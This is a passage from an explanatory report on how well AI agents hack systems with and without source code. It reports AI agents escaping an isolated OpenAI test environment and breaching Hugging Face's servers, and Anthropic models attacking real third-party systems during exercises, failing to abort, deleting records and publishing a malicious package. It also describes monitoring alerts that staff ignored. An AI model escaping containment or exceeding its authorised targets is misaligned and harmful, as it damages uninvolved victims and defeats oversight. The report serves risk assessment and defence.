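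Even the best participants found only a small part of the network's flaws. The ten professionals found 49 different flaws between them, most of which were each found by only one or two people. Nobody knows how many more the network had. Of those 49, ARTEMIS with mixed models must have missed at least 40, and the best professional missed at least 36.

The paper's abstract includes ARTEMIS's second place and a price of $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but these results come from different versions. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, while the $18 version came seventh. Over ten hours, the more expensive version cost about $66 per valid finding and the cheaper one about $30. Neither figure covers the cost of the researcher who watched the agents throughout, ready to stop them.

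ARTEMIS made some mistakes that a person with a browser would be unlikely to make. It reported successful logins when the site had only sent it back to the login page. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw behind a graphical interface that ARTEMIS had trouble using. But working without a browser also helped ARTEMIS once, when it broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers would not open it.

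Lin and colleagues then had ARTEMIS with GPT-5 retry four flaws that people had found and it had missed. They tried five levels of hint, from a detailed description down to only the machine's name, and allowed one attempt of up to two hours per flaw at each level. ARTEMIS found the flaw in 7 of 12 attempts with the three most detailed levels of hint, and in 1 of 8 with the two vaguest. The researchers conclude that ARTEMIS has more trouble recognising flaws than exploiting them.

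Each combination was tried only once, so individual results mean little. For example, ARTEMIS found one flaw when given only the machine's name but missed it when given the most detailed hint. The overall pattern is clearer. Agents had more trouble finding flaws than exploiting them, the opposite of Koyalwar's result on the Argus benchmark, where they mostly failed at the exploit. Every Argus target has a planted flaw, while most of the 8,000 machines on the university network may have had nothing worth finding. The harder step may therefore shift from exploitation on a benchmark to discovery on a large live network.

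The professionals got in through outdated server-management software, default or weak passwords, and flaws in web applications. Both arguments about source code applied to this network, because an attacker could have studied the server-management software in advance but had to probe the live systems to find the weak passwords.

The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and 15 participants are too few for firm conclusions about the ranking. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and let through suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. An unrestricted gift from OpenAI helped fund the work, although GPT-5 did not perform especially well in the paper's results.

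### A criminal zero-day

Google reported in May 2026 that it had identified what it believed was the first attacker to use a zero-day exploit developed with AI. Transmit Security cites this as evidence that criminals already use AI in real attacks. The incident supports that claim, but it isn't evidence of black-box ability, because Transmit Security doesn't say whether the attacker had the source code, or whether the AI found the flaw or only helped to write the exploit.

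### The breach of Hugging Face

Much more is known about a July 2026 attack that nobody ordered, in which AI agents escaped from an isolated environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on hacking tasks, including ExploitGym, which supplies the source code of the program to exploit. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work.

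Nobody had told the agents anything about Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents inferred that Hugging Face might store answers to the test. They also found login credentials that some Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. These credentials are the kind of inside information that testers are given in a grey-box test, but the agents found them on their own.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, as OpenAI describes in its technical report. They obtained credentials for the company's internal systems and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. It took them less than 13 hours to get from one server to administrator-level access in several groups of servers. They also tried various other attacks that failed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026)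 reports no evidence that the agents altered its public models or datasets.

OpenAI concludes that advanced models can find and exploit new attack paths in real systems “without source-code access”. This is fair if it means that nobody gave the agents Hugging Face's private code, but the attack wasn't black-box throughout. Some of the software that Hugging Face uses to process datasets is open-source, so agents with internet access could have studied it before breaking in. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), also shows that the agents obtained the affected server program's source code during the intrusion, after which they knew more than an outside tester would.

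The agents escaped from OpenAI's environment by using an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a commercial product that OpenAI ran on its own network to supply software packages. Customers can install Artifactory on their own machines, so an attacker could study a copy at leisure, though these agents may not have done so. The incident as a whole therefore included attacks on both a widely sold product and one company's own systems.

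The incident can't be used to compare the two models involved. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for less, but the agents shared credentials and methods through an improvised message board. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent reproduced an exploit that the research model had already carried out, so the incident doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol could have found that exploit alone.

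### Anthropic's four incidents

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic has described four incidents, all in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Each exercise gave the model a fictional scenario, a target machine and a flag to retrieve. The model was told it had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected.

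| Model | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
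| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts and stopped when it realised that they were real |

The real victims weren't part of the exercises, so the models' instructions are unlikely to have included the victims' code, though the models could have found public code online. In the Mythos 5 incident, access to code wouldn't have mattered much, because the model entered the database with credentials leaked from one of the 15 systems.

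Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. None of the instructions in the four incidents specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. Opus 4.7's mistake matters to an owner who orders a penetration test because an agent that tests from outside may come across a similarly named company or a supplier's server, while one that only reads code can't attack anybody.

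### Why incidents give no success rate

An incident can show that an attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed. An agent that breaks into one company may have tried two companies or ten thousand. Companies that resisted usually don't know they were targets, or have no reason to publish it. Criminals don't publish their failures either, and their victims may never discover the successful attacks.

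Anthropic's search comes closest to a full count, but it doesn't give the success rate of attacks on real systems. The company first scanned about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs. Six out of 141,000 is about 0.004%, but most of those runs never attacked a real system. Calculating the success rate would require the number of runs that did.

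The first search also missed some relevant records, so the incident with Opus 4.6 went unnoticed until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. That makes it less likely that the company overlooked a similar incident, but more records without attacks don't help to calculate a success rate.

Anthropic also recreated the Mythos 5 situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These figures measure willingness, not skill. A model that attacks less often will cause fewer incidents even if it is better at breaking in, so incident counts can't show which model is better at attacking.

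Incidents also provide no comparison between attacks with and without access to the target's code. For example, nobody knows whether OpenAI's agents would have entered Hugging Face sooner if they had started with access to its private repositories.

### What owners can do with the code

The owner of a private application can give an agent the code, user accounts, documentation and a copy of the system that it can safely break. An outside attacker starts with none of these. The owner can therefore run a white-box search, which is easier than the black-box search the attacker has to run.

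This advantage reduces the risk but may not remove it. Suppose a portal has 20 flaws, and an attacker without the code has a 10% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The attacker's chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the owner uses an agent with the code to find and fix 16 of the flaws, that chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. But if ten such attackers try independently, the chance that at least one of them finds a flaw is 98.5%.

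In reality, agents tend to miss the same flaws, so ten attackers would gain less than this. The flaws that remain after a white-box test may also be harder than average to find from outside. Still, a company that expects many attackers can't rely on one good test and should repeat the search as the software changes and better models appear.

Owners also need to test from outside, as Boodaei recommends, because a code audit can miss a forgotten server or a wrong setting. The code is best used to supplement an outside test.

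The owner doesn't have this advantage with open-source components and unpatched known flaws, since the attacker can read the same code. Security then depends on how fast the owner installs fixes. In the FrontierCyber example, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a flaw days before users could install the fix. An owner in that position can't fix the flaw any faster, but can limit what an intruder could reach through the component.

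Safeguards on commercial models can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face asked leading commercial models to analyse the records of the attack, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. OpenAI's agents did not face these blocks because OpenAI had switched off their safeguards. Hugging Face analysed the records with the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead, and it advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

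### Alarms and noise

Most benchmarks have no security staff to notice and respond to an attack. Boodaei points out that benchmark targets are stable, while real applications have other users, changing data and defences that block suspicious activity. An agent that sends too many requests or repeats itself may be easier to spot than a skilled person. Finding flaws without being detected is a separate skill, and a count of flaws found doesn't measure it.

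Alarms probably hinder an attacker without the code more than one who has studied it, because the first has to send more requests to the live system. In an invented example, each test request has a one in 1,000 chance of making the defenders block the attacker. An agent that needs 3,000 requests to find and prove a flaw would finish unblocked about 5% of the time, compared with 98% for an attacker who developed the exploit on a private copy and needs only 20 requests. Benchmarks without defenders may therefore overstate black-box performance more than white-box performance.

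Alarms help only if somebody acts on them in time. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to pick out real threats, detected the attack, but the agents had already spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by the company's agents on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test.

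Benchmarks can also make agents look less dangerous than they are. OpenAI's agents used credentials that strangers had left in public, ran parts of the attack from other companies' services and passed their discoveries to agents in later runs. A benchmark that gives one agent an isolated application and a fixed budget offers none of these opportunities.
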